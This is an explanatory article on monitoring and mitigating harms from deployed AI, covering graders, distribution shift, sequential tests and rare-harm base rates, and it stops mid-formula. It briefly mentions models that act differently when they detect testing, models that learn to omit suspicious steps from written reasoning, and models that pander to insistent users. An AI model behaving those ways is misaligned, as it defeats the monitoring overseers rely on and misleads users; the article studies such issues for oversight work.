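# Monitoring and mitigating harms from deployed AI, and why both depend on understanding model behaviour

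## How monitoring and mitigation work, and what they must know about a model

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly measuring an AI system after it has gone into real use. Mitigation is any change that makes a harm from that system rarer or less severe, such as retraining the model, filtering its output, limiting access to it, or replacing it with an earlier version (a rollback). Each is of little use without the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes monitoring mainly as a means of detection and escalation. Its value depends on whether a warning leads in time to a response such as human review or restricted access.

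Developers also test their systems before release, but those tests leave gaps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers mostly work in controlled settings. A model may also answer the same input differently each time. Some models recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently with real users.

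A common claim is that monitoring and mitigation are only as good as the operator's knowledge of the system. That knowledge has four parts: what the system does, how often, under which conditions, and why. An operator can have some of these without the rest. A law firm may know that its research tool invents a court case in about one answer in 200 without knowing which questions trigger this or what in the model causes it. Whether the claim is right therefore depends on which parts each monitoring or mitigation task requires.

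### What counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues, writing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. They define "monitoring" as any measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly during that period. This excludes measuring the spread of AI through the economy. They distinguish six categories within that scope.

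A hypothetical online shop illustrates the categories. It runs a chatbot on a language model rented from an outside developer. The shop gives refunds within 30 days, except on sale items, but the chatbot sometimes promises refunds that this policy doesn't allow.

| Category | What it asks | What the shop could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers that match the refund policy |
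| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether customers understand the answers and know that a machine wrote them |
| Security | Where is the system open to attack or misuse? | Attempts to trick the chatbot into granting refunds |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Whether answers respect consumer law |
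| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Effects on shoppers of many shops using one model |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A false refund promise is a functional failure, may breach consumer law, and is also a security problem if customers have learned how to extract it. The categories also don't specify what to count. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what exactly to monitor, or what to do when they found an anomaly.

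### Where an operator can watch

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists five points at which developers and operators can observe a system. One is the hardware. Records of computing use help verify that a model runs under the proper conditions, but they reveal little about its answers. By checking inputs, developers and operators can spot a suspicious request before any harm occurs. Outputs contain the behaviour itself, so they are the natural place for the shop to look.

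The remaining two points to monitor are closer to the causes of a model's behaviour. Researchers can examine a model's internal computations, the numerical activity inside the network, for early signs of unsafe behaviour. They can also read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before a final answer. A shop that rents its model usually cannot see the internal computations. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model trained with feedback on its written reasoning may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted output.

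Ziosi and colleagues count feedback channels and incident data among the sources for assessing a deployed model. User reports, which come from outside the system, can reveal harms that nobody had thought to define, but they arrive late and unevenly. A customer who receives a generous promise from a shop's AI has no reason to complain until the shop refuses to pay. By then, the billing department may have the complaint while the software team has the transcript. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems.

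### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring starts before any data come in. In the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), the first step is to define expected behaviour, with baselines for comparison and acceptable ranges. Operators then collect evidence from the running system and use it to correct faults. The review also warns of silent failures, which harm users without causing a software error. The chatbot's promises are silent failures, since every reply goes out on time and in good English.

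**Defining the harm.** The shop has to decide what counts as a false promise. "You will get your money back" clearly counts if the item was on sale, but "You should be able to return that" is less clear. A behaviour taxonomy is a written list of the behaviours to track, with rules for deciding when each has occurred. Writing one uses knowledge of *what* the system does, and mistakes here carry through to every later step. If the rules cover only explicit promises, for example, the shop will never count the hints.

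**Choosing a signal.** A search for the word "refund" would flag correct answers about refunds and miss a false promise worded as "we'll send your money back". The shop could instead use a grader, an AI model that checks each transcript for the defined behaviour. The grader also needs the order record, because the transcript may not mention that the item was on sale. The shop again draws on *what*, along with some idea of when a promise is false.

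*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer separates real problems from noise. Suppose the chatbot handles 40,000 conversations a month and makes a false promise in 200 of them, a behaviour rate of 0.5%. The grader scores each conversation, and the shop sets a threshold score above which a person reviews it.

- With a low threshold, the grader flags 900 conversations, of which 180 contain a false promise. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 180/200, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, is 180/900, or 20%.
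- With a high threshold, it flags 150 conversations, of which 120 contain a false promise. Sensitivity falls to 60% and precision rises to 80%.

The better choice depends on how much harm a missed promise does and how many transcripts the staff can read. The calculations of precision and sensitivity both use *how often* the model makes these promises, but sensitivity is harder to calculate. Staff can work out precision by reading the flagged conversations. Sensitivity requires the total of 200, which includes promises the grader missed, so staff must also read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

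**Investigating.** The staff compare the false promises with ordinary conversations. Most of the false promises concern sale items, although few customers ask about those. The staff now know when false promises are more likely, which narrows the search for a cause, but this is still a correlation.

**Finding the cause.** This is the only step in which the shop investigates why the chatbot makes these promises. Two explanations fit the pattern. The policy pages the chatbot looks up may still include an old one without the sale exception. Or the model may give way to customers who insist, and buyers of sale items may insist more. The second explanation is plausible because developers train models on human approval, which can make the models pander to users. To decide between the two, the shop can remove the old page and replay the same conversations, several times each because the answers vary.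 It can then put the page back and replay them with the insistence edited out. If the promises stop only when the page is gone, the page is the cause.

**Changing something.** The shop deletes the page. Whoever makes such a decision needs to know which interventions are available and what each is likely to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists both among the things overseers must be aware of. How much they need to know about the cause varies widely between remedies.

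**Checking that the change worked.** The shop measures again with the same definition, grader and threshold. If the count drops from 200 to 40, the deletion may have worked, or the sale may have ended, which would be a distribution shift (a change in the inputs the system receives). The shop can remove most of that doubt by comparing the rate before and after the deletion among sale-item conversations only. It should also count refusals of legitimate refunds, in case the deletion has caused a new harm. The check requires knowing *what*, *how often* and *when*, and it works even if the shop is wrong about the cause. If the staff had blamed insistent customers and rewritten the chatbot's instructions, an unchanged rate would have shown them their mistake.

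### Mitigations ranked by the understanding they need

Suspending a system, or one user's access to it, takes the least knowledge. The operator must know only that something is wrong and that it is serious enough to justify the lost service. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "Big Red Button" for every risky change, a simple action that reverts whatever triggered the problem. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the person who had submitted a bad change unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread.

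Rollback requires slightly more understanding. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, calls it the most common example of a remedy that works on many kinds of outage without a full understanding of any of them. She argues that a team should stop the damage before studying it, because users suffer while engineers investigate, and broadly useful remedies are easier to build than faster ways of finding causes. Engineers must still diagnose what kind of failure they face, she adds. If a new release is causing errors and they move traffic to another site, the errors will reappear when that site gets the release too. In the shop's case, restoring last month's language model would not help, because the fault lies in a document. Rollback also needs an earlier version without the fault, and there is none if the behaviour has been present since launch.

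To limit permissions, an operator needs to know what the system can reach, such as files, payment tools or the open internet, but doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour. The operator can then block access to whatever could do damage before anyone notices a problem, whereas suspension and rollback only help afterwards. Operators can suspend or roll back a system without knowing why the problem occurred, but they still need a monitor to detect it, and therefore a definition of the harm.

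A filter blocks inputs or outputs of a specified kind, so someone has to define the behaviour first. Its error rate must also be tolerable. If the shop turned its low-threshold grader into an automatic filter, the filter would block 720 harmless conversations a month to stop 180 false promises.

Targeted retraining requires specific examples of a failure, and attackers keep finding failures that the training did not include, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Examples may also not be enough. If the shop trained its model on corrected refund conversations but left the old page in place, it would be teaching the model to disregard a document it is supposed to follow, and the model might then disregard correct pages too.

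Understanding a model's behaviour allows more precise remedies. Suspending a chatbot stops its correct answers too, while deleting the one page that causes an error leaves them intact. Safety engineers also rank remedies by how reliably they prevent harm. Their ranking, which Ziosi and colleagues take from an international standard for product safety, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. For AI, this often favours the remedies that require the most knowledge, since changing what a model learns is closer to safe design than putting a filter around it. Removing a function altogether is also safe design, but it requires little knowledge of the model. A chatbot with no connection to the payment system cannot pay out a wrong refund, whatever goes on inside the model.

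### Whether understanding has to come first

Some argue that measurement must precede control. Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said that effective governance of AI starts with developing metrics for trust, according to Defense One's *'Major Technical Challenges' Hinder Path to Responsible AI, NIST Official Says* (2023). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the agency is now revising, says that risks are hard to measure when they are poorly defined or not adequately understood. It adds that a failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. Bengio and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about society's defences against AI, writing that targeted measures are difficult to design without a clear idea of which risks are most likely or consequential. On this view, an operator who restricts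 a system without measuring it cannot know whether the restriction addresses the main danger or whether it helped.

The opposing view starts from the limits of supervision. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved roughly 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The company has put most of its engineering effort on this problem into containment, which restricts what an agent can do. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's example that passwords and keys cannot leak if they never enter an agent's closed environment, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state the general principle that enforced permissions can prevent some harmful actions without anyone having identified each dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues likewise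 accept that restricting a system's ability to post online or edit files can prevent unexpected harms.

Closing a channel prevents harm through it, provided that it really is closed. Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment itself. A larger difficulty is that some harms come through the system's ordinary output alone. A chatbot cut off from the payment system can't make wrong payments, but it still makes false promises that customers rely on. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about text-only systems, whose users can act on what they read.

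The two camps disagree less about emergencies than their slogans suggest. NIST's framework advises that where severe harm is occurring, development and deployment should cease safely until people can manage the risk, and it does not require an explanation first. The camps disagree more about systems that cause harm through the same function that makes them useful. A shop could prevent false promises about refunds by forbidding its chatbot to discuss them, but the chatbot would then lose much of its purpose. To keep the function, the shop must know at least what the false promises look like and how often they occur. Where a restriction is enough, the operator needs to know less about the model than about the system's surroundings: which tools the system can reach, who acts on its output, and whether earlier restrictions still apply after someone connects a new tool.

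## Theory: judging a deployed model when the right answers are not seen

The online shop could count its chatbot's false promises because staff could check any transcript against the order record. Many operators have no such record. A bank that predicts loan defaults may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. A clinic may need a laboratory test to confirm a diagnosis, and it can't pay to test every patient. Statisticians call the true answer or result an outcome label. An operator without labels has only the model's inputs and outputs to judge whether it still works.

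The accuracy that developers measured before release still applies as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it may no longer apply after a distribution shift. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that an operator with labelled cases from before a shift but only unlabelled ones from after it cannot work out the model's new accuracy without assuming something about the kind of shift.

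### Two shifts that look the same

Suppose a clinic uses a simple model to predict which patients with a cough have flu. The only input, x, is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 if not. The outcome, y, is 1 if the patient has flu and 0 if not. The model predicts y = x, so it diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever and in nobody else. At first, half the patients have a fever, and flu affects 90% of them and 30% of the rest. The model is therefore correct for 90% of patients with a fever and 70% of those without, and its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%.

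A few months later, 70% of patients have a fever. The clinic has no laboratory results yet.

Perhaps a neighbouring clinic has started sending over its feverish patients. The mix of inputs, P(x), has then changed, but the chance of each outcome given the input, P(y|x), has not, so a patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift ("covariate" means an input). Accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84%.

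Alternatively, flu may be spreading, so that more patients have it but it produces a fever as often as before. This is called label shift. P(y) changes while P(x|y), the chance of each input given the outcome, stays the same. Originally, 60% of patients had flu. Of these, 75% had a fever, compared with 12.5% of patients without flu. For 70% of patients to have a fever, the share with flu, q, must satisfy 0.75q + 0.125(1 − q) = 0.7, which gives q = 92%. The model is right about 75% of patients with flu and 87.5% of those without, so its accuracy falls to 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.875 = 76%.

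| Per 1,000 patients | Fever and flu | Fever, no flu | Flu, no fever | Neither | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 450 | 50 | 150 | 350 | 800 |
| After covariate shift | 630 | 70 | 90 | 210 | 840 |
| After label shift | 690 | 10 | 230 | 70 | 760 |

The clinic's records show only 700 patients with a fever and 300 without, whether the cause is a flu wave or extra patients from next door. Collecting more records would not help tell the two apart, since a million of them would show the same 70% with a fever. The difference matters to patients because the model wrongly clears 230 of the 300 people without a fever in a flu wave, compared with 90 if the extra patients came from next door.

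### The impossibility result

Accuracy on the new data is identifiable if the available data allow only one value for it. Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, without further assumptions, this holds if and only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine P(y|x) in the new data.

One direction of the proof is easy, because anyone who knows how outcomes depend on inputs, P(y|x), can calculate any model's accuracy. For the other direction, suppose that two versions of P(y|x), A and B, both fit everything the operator has seen. A model that predicts 0 wherever A makes y = 1 more likely than B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely, will make more errors if A is true than if B is. The operator cannot tell from the data which is true. This model was constructed for the proof, and another model might by luck be equally accurate under both versions, but an operator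 could not tell this from the unlabelled data.

This implies Corollary 1, that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Any formula the clinic applies to its records will return one number, which cannot be right in both of the last two rows of the table.

An assumption makes the calculation straightforward. Under covariate shift, the operator weights each old labelled case by its current P(x) divided by its old P(x). Feverish patients count 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times and the others 0.6 times, which gives an estimate of 84%. This also requires every kind of input seen now to have appeared in the old data. Under label shift, the weights come from the outcomes instead, so flu patients count 92/60 times and the others 8/40 times, which gives 76%. Both calculations use the same old cases and differ only in the assumption.

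Real shifts may fit neither assumption. During an epidemic, for example, the share of infected people changes, and the symptoms may also change because of mutations or partly effective vaccines (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*). Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the outcomes and a few inputs to shift together. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Departures rise in some states and fall in others, but the customers who leave in any given state look the same as before. Chen and colleagues proved that unlabelled data are enough to estimate performance in such cases if the remaining inputs differ sufficiently between outcomes. This condition fails if more than half of the inputs may shift. On real datasets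 with natural shifts, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. Their assumption is weaker than the usual ones, but an operator still cannot fully confirm it without labels.

The clinic could distinguish the two explanations with a few laboratory tests. Suppose it tested 20 patients without a fever. About 6 would have flu if the extra patients came from the neighbouring clinic, and about 15 would if there were a flu wave. A phone call to that clinic might also settle the question. So the theorem supports the claim that monitoring depends on understanding, though in an unexpected way. The clinic fully understands its model, which is a single rule, but it doesn't know why its patients have changed.

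### Tests for changed inputs

An easier question is whether the inputs have changed at all. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting such changes in images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Each method takes a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones, and calculates how surprising the difference between them would be if both came from the same source. Statisticians have reliable tests of this kind for a single number, such as a patient's age, but an image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a few. The most effective way to do this was to use the output of a classifier already trained on the old data. If a digit classifier suddenly labels far fewer images as zeros, for example, the images have probably changed.

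Another method is to train a new classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance, the inputs have changed. The classifier also ranks the new inputs by how much they differ from the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the most unusual ones and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them.

That is a sensible use of a few labels, but it would mislead the flu clinic. Fever has become more common, so feverish patients look most typical of the new data. The model classifies 90% of them correctly after the covariate shift and almost 99% after the label shift. Either result would reassure the clinic, even though the extra errors in a flu wave are all among patients without a fever.

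These tests work only when harm comes with a visible change in the inputs. They miss any change in P(y|x) that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as a new virus strain that causes the same symptoms in different people. They also flag harmless changes. *Failing Loudly* acknowledges that distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, notes that most research still detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance.

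### Tests that wait for labels

If some labels arrive, even late, the operator can measure errors directly, but random variation can still cause false alarms. A clinic that tests its model every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 weeks if the weeks are independent. If the clinic requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it will have fewer false alarms but notice real problems later.

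Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a sequential test, one that remains valid however often the operator looks. It works as follows.

1. The operator chooses a measure of error and the largest increase that it will tolerate, say 5 percentage points.
2. From labelled data collected before release, it calculates an upper bound on the original error rate. If the measured rate was 10%, the bound might be 12%.
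3. As labels arrive after release, it keeps updating a lower bound on the average error rate since release. This bound is built to hold at all times at once, with high probability.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance, here 17%.

If the average error never rises by more than the tolerance, even if the data shift, the chance of *ever* raising an alarm stays below a limit that the operator sets in advance. The guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded measure of error, but no assumption about the form of the shift.

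Of the four parts of understanding, the test requires the operator to know what counts as an error, and it then shows how often errors occur but not why. That is enough to justify a rollback. The test needs labels that represent the cases the model now handles. If a bank learns the outcome only for applicants it lent to, the test can't measure the model's errors on those it turned away.

The test can also be slow, because it tracks the average error rate since release, and a long good record hides a recent decline. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 34 days to pass 15%. The lower bound passes its own threshold even later, and any delay in the labels adds to the wait. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a variant that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of them does, so that earlier good results don't dilute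 the evidence of a recent decline.

Later methods are also designed to identify the kind of shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shifts and classifies harmful shifts as either extreme covariate shifts or changes in P(y|x). The 2026 paper criticises such detectors for not linking detection to a procedure for responding.

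### Estimated errors in place of labels

When no labels arrive, an operator can try to estimate the model's accuracy. The impossibility result means that no method will always work, but some may work often. Garg and colleagues themselves propose one that uses the model's confidence in each prediction. If the model was right in 80% of the old labelled cases, the operator finds the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceeded. The share of new cases that exceed the same level is the model's estimated accuracy on the new data. On most of their benchmarks, which included photographs, satellite images and product reviews, the estimate was off by less than 5 percentage points on average. When the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups of a familiar class, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset.

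A model's confidence is most reliable when new cases are similar to those it was trained on. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that comparing several models is not a safe substitute, because their agreement can increase even while they are consistently wrong. It proposes checking the deployed model against a large general-purpose model trained on much broader data, which generally gave better performance estimates than earlier methods.

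In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt the sequential test to work with estimated errors. They train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. Using old labelled data, they choose a cut-off above which a predicted error usually means a large real one. After release, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm if that share rises too far.

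The second model, which predicts the first model's errors, can be useful even when its predictions are imprecise. Amoukou and colleagues trained prediction models on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, after removing most examples of one subgroup. They then gradually added that subgroup back to simulate a change in the data after release. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they still identified between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors. Usually no more than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

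The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of cases the second model wrongly flags does not rise after release. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests, but an operator without labels cannot check whether it holds. Even if it does, the monitor could still miss a real failure.

In the flu clinic, an error predictor trained on the old data would learn that the model is wrong about 10% of feverish patients and 30% of the others. If a flu wave raises the share of feverish patients to 70%, the estimated error falls from 20% to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%, while the true error rises to 24%. Real models have many inputs, some of which may reveal a label shift, and Amoukou and colleagues report good detection of label shifts in their experiments. Still, a predictor of past errors works only while the same inputs keep producing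 the same errors.

### Extensions to language models

A language model's inputs are free text, and they change all the time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared samples of 1,000 prompts from before and after deployment, and found significant shifts over time, between groups of users and between regions. A test for changed inputs would therefore raise frequent alarms on a busy chatbot, whether or not its answers had become worse. Some shifts are also hard to measure using the model itself. According to *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), language models fail to capture some relevant variables in a text, even ones a human reader would notice, and a shift in those variables can distort an evaluation on new data.

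A more direct approach has a grader check the answers and uses a few true labels to correct the grader. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the sequential test. In its simplest form, the method takes the grader's estimate of the error rate on the unlabelled cases and adds a correction, which is the true error rate on the labelled cases minus the grader's estimate for those same cases. A poor grader makes the combined estimate noisier but does not bias it, so the limit on false alarms holds whatever the grader's quality.

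Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small language model that answered exam and common-sense questions. Each step brought one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they added questions too hard for the model, and its average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. With the labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding the grader brought this forward to about step 500, or about 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest grader they tried. The gain is modest. By default they also accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high. In a separate experiment with images, a monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm, even though the model's error had passed the limit.

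Zhang and colleagues' method requires new labels at every step. Many operators instead label one batch of answers, measure the grader's mistakes once, and reuse the correction for months. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this goes wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If 75% of a chatbot's answers are correct, the grader accepts 0.9 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 75%. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the operator concludes that the grader's score needs no correction. If the chatbot's accuracy then falls to 50%, the grader accepts 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%, and the operator sees a drop of 15 points when the real one is 25.

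*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the simple correction is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the labelled batch and the new answers come from the same population. Lee and colleagues use an older formula that allows the chatbot's accuracy to change. It takes the share of all answers the grader accepts (60%), subtracts the share of incorrect answers it accepts (30%), and divides by the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers (90% − 30%), which gives an estimated accuracy of 50%. This works if those two acceptance rates have not changed, which is the label-shift assumption with the grader's verdict in place of the fever. It would fail if the new mistakes were subtler than the old ones, because the grader would then accept more of them. Labelling a few recent answers each month would reveal this.

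### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

When people act on a prediction, the label is no longer the right answer, unlike the late or expensive labels discussed so far. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients who are likely to deteriorate, as sepsis alerts do. Of 100 flagged patients, 60 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of those 60 deteriorations. The hospital then logs 100 warnings and 20 deteriorations, a precision of 20%. The model's true precision is 60%, because 60 patients would have deteriorated without the extra treatment.

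A much worse model could produce the same log. If only 20 of the 100 patients had been in danger and treatment had helped none of them, the log would also show 20 deteriorations. The hospital should keep the model in the first case and perhaps withdraw it in the second. Retraining on the log would make things worse, because the new model would learn that patients like these are at low risk and might stop flagging them.

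*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes such cases as a distribution shift that the deployment itself causes. It gives the example of a navigation app whose fastest route becomes congested because so many drivers follow it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes that operators set aside a batch of cases at regular intervals for an intervention test, which gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the predictions are altering outcomes.

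If extra treatment alters patients' outcomes, one remedy is to look only at patients who did not receive it. These patients are not typical, because doctors tend to leave low-risk patients untreated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare untreated patients from different periods who had the same predicted risk. They prove that this gives valid results if either of two conditions holds.

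One condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would deteriorate. Suppose doctors leave 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a shortage of beds. About 12 of the 20 will deteriorate, so the hospital can estimate the true rate of 60%. If doctors also rely on other information, the comparison still works if the hospital records that information and accounts for it.

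Under the other condition, doctors can use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias must stay constant. If they leave the 20 healthiest-looking patients untreated and only 6 of them deteriorate, the hospital sees a rate of 30% instead of the 60% for all flagged patients. If that 30-point gap never changes, a later rise to 40% among the untreated still means a real rise of 10 points among all flagged patients. But the gap will change if doctors come to trust the model more and override it only in the most obvious cases.

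Feng and colleagues combined this comparison with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations over time until they exceed a limit. They applied it to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model, while a continually retrained version remained accurate. A hospital that retrains its model this way has to keep the cases used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring, or the two will contaminate each other.

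A hospital can also use a lottery to create a suitable group of untreated patients. If each flagged patient has a 20% chance of receiving only standard care, each untreated patient represents five flagged patients, and 12 deteriorations among 20 untreated patients again give 60 in 100. The hospital then doesn't need to know why doctors treat some patients and not others. But the treatment in this example prevents two-thirds of deteriorations, so withholding it from 20 patients would lead to about 8 preventable deteriorations. A lottery is easier to defend when less is at stake. For example, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, where the extra treatment is a follow-up appointment.

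Without a lottery, the hospital can estimate each patient's chance of treatment from its records and weight the patients accordingly. Before monitoring starts, it needs a period of observation to learn how doctors respond to the model. The method works only if every patient has some chance of each treatment and doctors do not act on relevant information that the records lack. The hospital cannot verify these conditions from its data.

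Feng and colleagues compared such options in simulations in which the model suddenly became less accurate. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the whole population was affected, partly because treatment had already made the model look inaccurate, but it was among the slowest in some other situations. The most sensitive of the corrected methods checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. This method does not require every patient to have a chance of each treatment, and it worked about as well without a lottery as with one. It still assumes that doctors use no relevant unrecorded information, and its alarms are harder to interpret because a minor flaw in one small group can set them off.

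All these remedies except the lottery require the hospital to know how its doctors use the model, which it cannot learn from studying the model alone. The problem gets harder as the model becomes more accurate, because doctors are then more likely to follow it every time, and a hospital that treats every flagged patient has no untreated ones to compare them with.

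## Theory: detecting and estimating rare harms

In the hospital example, 60 of the 100 flagged patients were in danger. When a harm is rare, even monitors that make few mistakes rarely reach that precision. Rarity also makes a harm hard to find before release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that so many people use these models that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

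### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice about medicine doses in 100 of them. A grader checks every conversation. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it catches 95 of the 100. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags, is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is therefore 95/(95 + 9,999), or 0.94%. If each transcript takes two minutes to read, the operator needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to read all the flagged ones.

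Common ways of reporting a monitor's quality hide this problem. The grader judges 99% of conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. The first grader would also have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and sensitivity for rare events, but warns that they can mislead if those events are too common in the test data. It also advises reporting false alarms relative to the number of harmless cases, which shows how much work they create.

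Improving the grader's sensitivity would hardly increase its precision. To reach a precision of 50%, the grader could raise only 95 false alarms a day, a rate of 95/999,900, or about 0.0095%. This is roughly a hundredth of the original false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
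| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a less precise detector. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100.

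A precision of 0.94% can still be useful. If staff read 1,000 flagged conversations, they will find about nine harmful ones, whereas 1,000 random conversations will usually contain none. Whether that precision is high enough depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. Adding a pharmacist's phone number to 9,999 harmless conversations is a minor inconvenience to users, but suspending 9,999 innocent users a day would be unacceptable.

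### Looking where the harm is

An operator that knows where the harm occurs can also raise precision without improving the grader. Suppose a search for medicine names picks out 20,000 of the million conversations, and these contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The share of harmful conversations, or base rate, is 0.4% in this group, compared with 0.01% overall. When run only on this group, the same grader flags 76 harmful conversations and about 199 harmless ones, so its precision is 28%.

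Checking only this group lowers overall sensitivity from 95% to 76%, because the operator misses the 20 harmful conversations outside it. Users in those conversations may have misspelled a medicine's name or used slang. The gain in precision may also be smaller than calculated, because harmless questions about doses look more like harmful ones than recipe requests do. If the false-alarm rate within the group were 5%, precision would be about 7%, which is still more than seven times the original figure.

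Here, knowing *when* a behaviour occurs has a measurable benefit, and the operator doesn't need to know *why* it occurs. But the knowledge has to be current. If users start asking about doses by sending photographs of pill packets, the search will miss those questions, and the drop in alarms will look like an improvement.

### What a clean test shows

Before release, a developer may test the chatbot many times and see no dangerous advice at all. Suppose it runs n independent tests. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

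(1 − p)^n = 0.05

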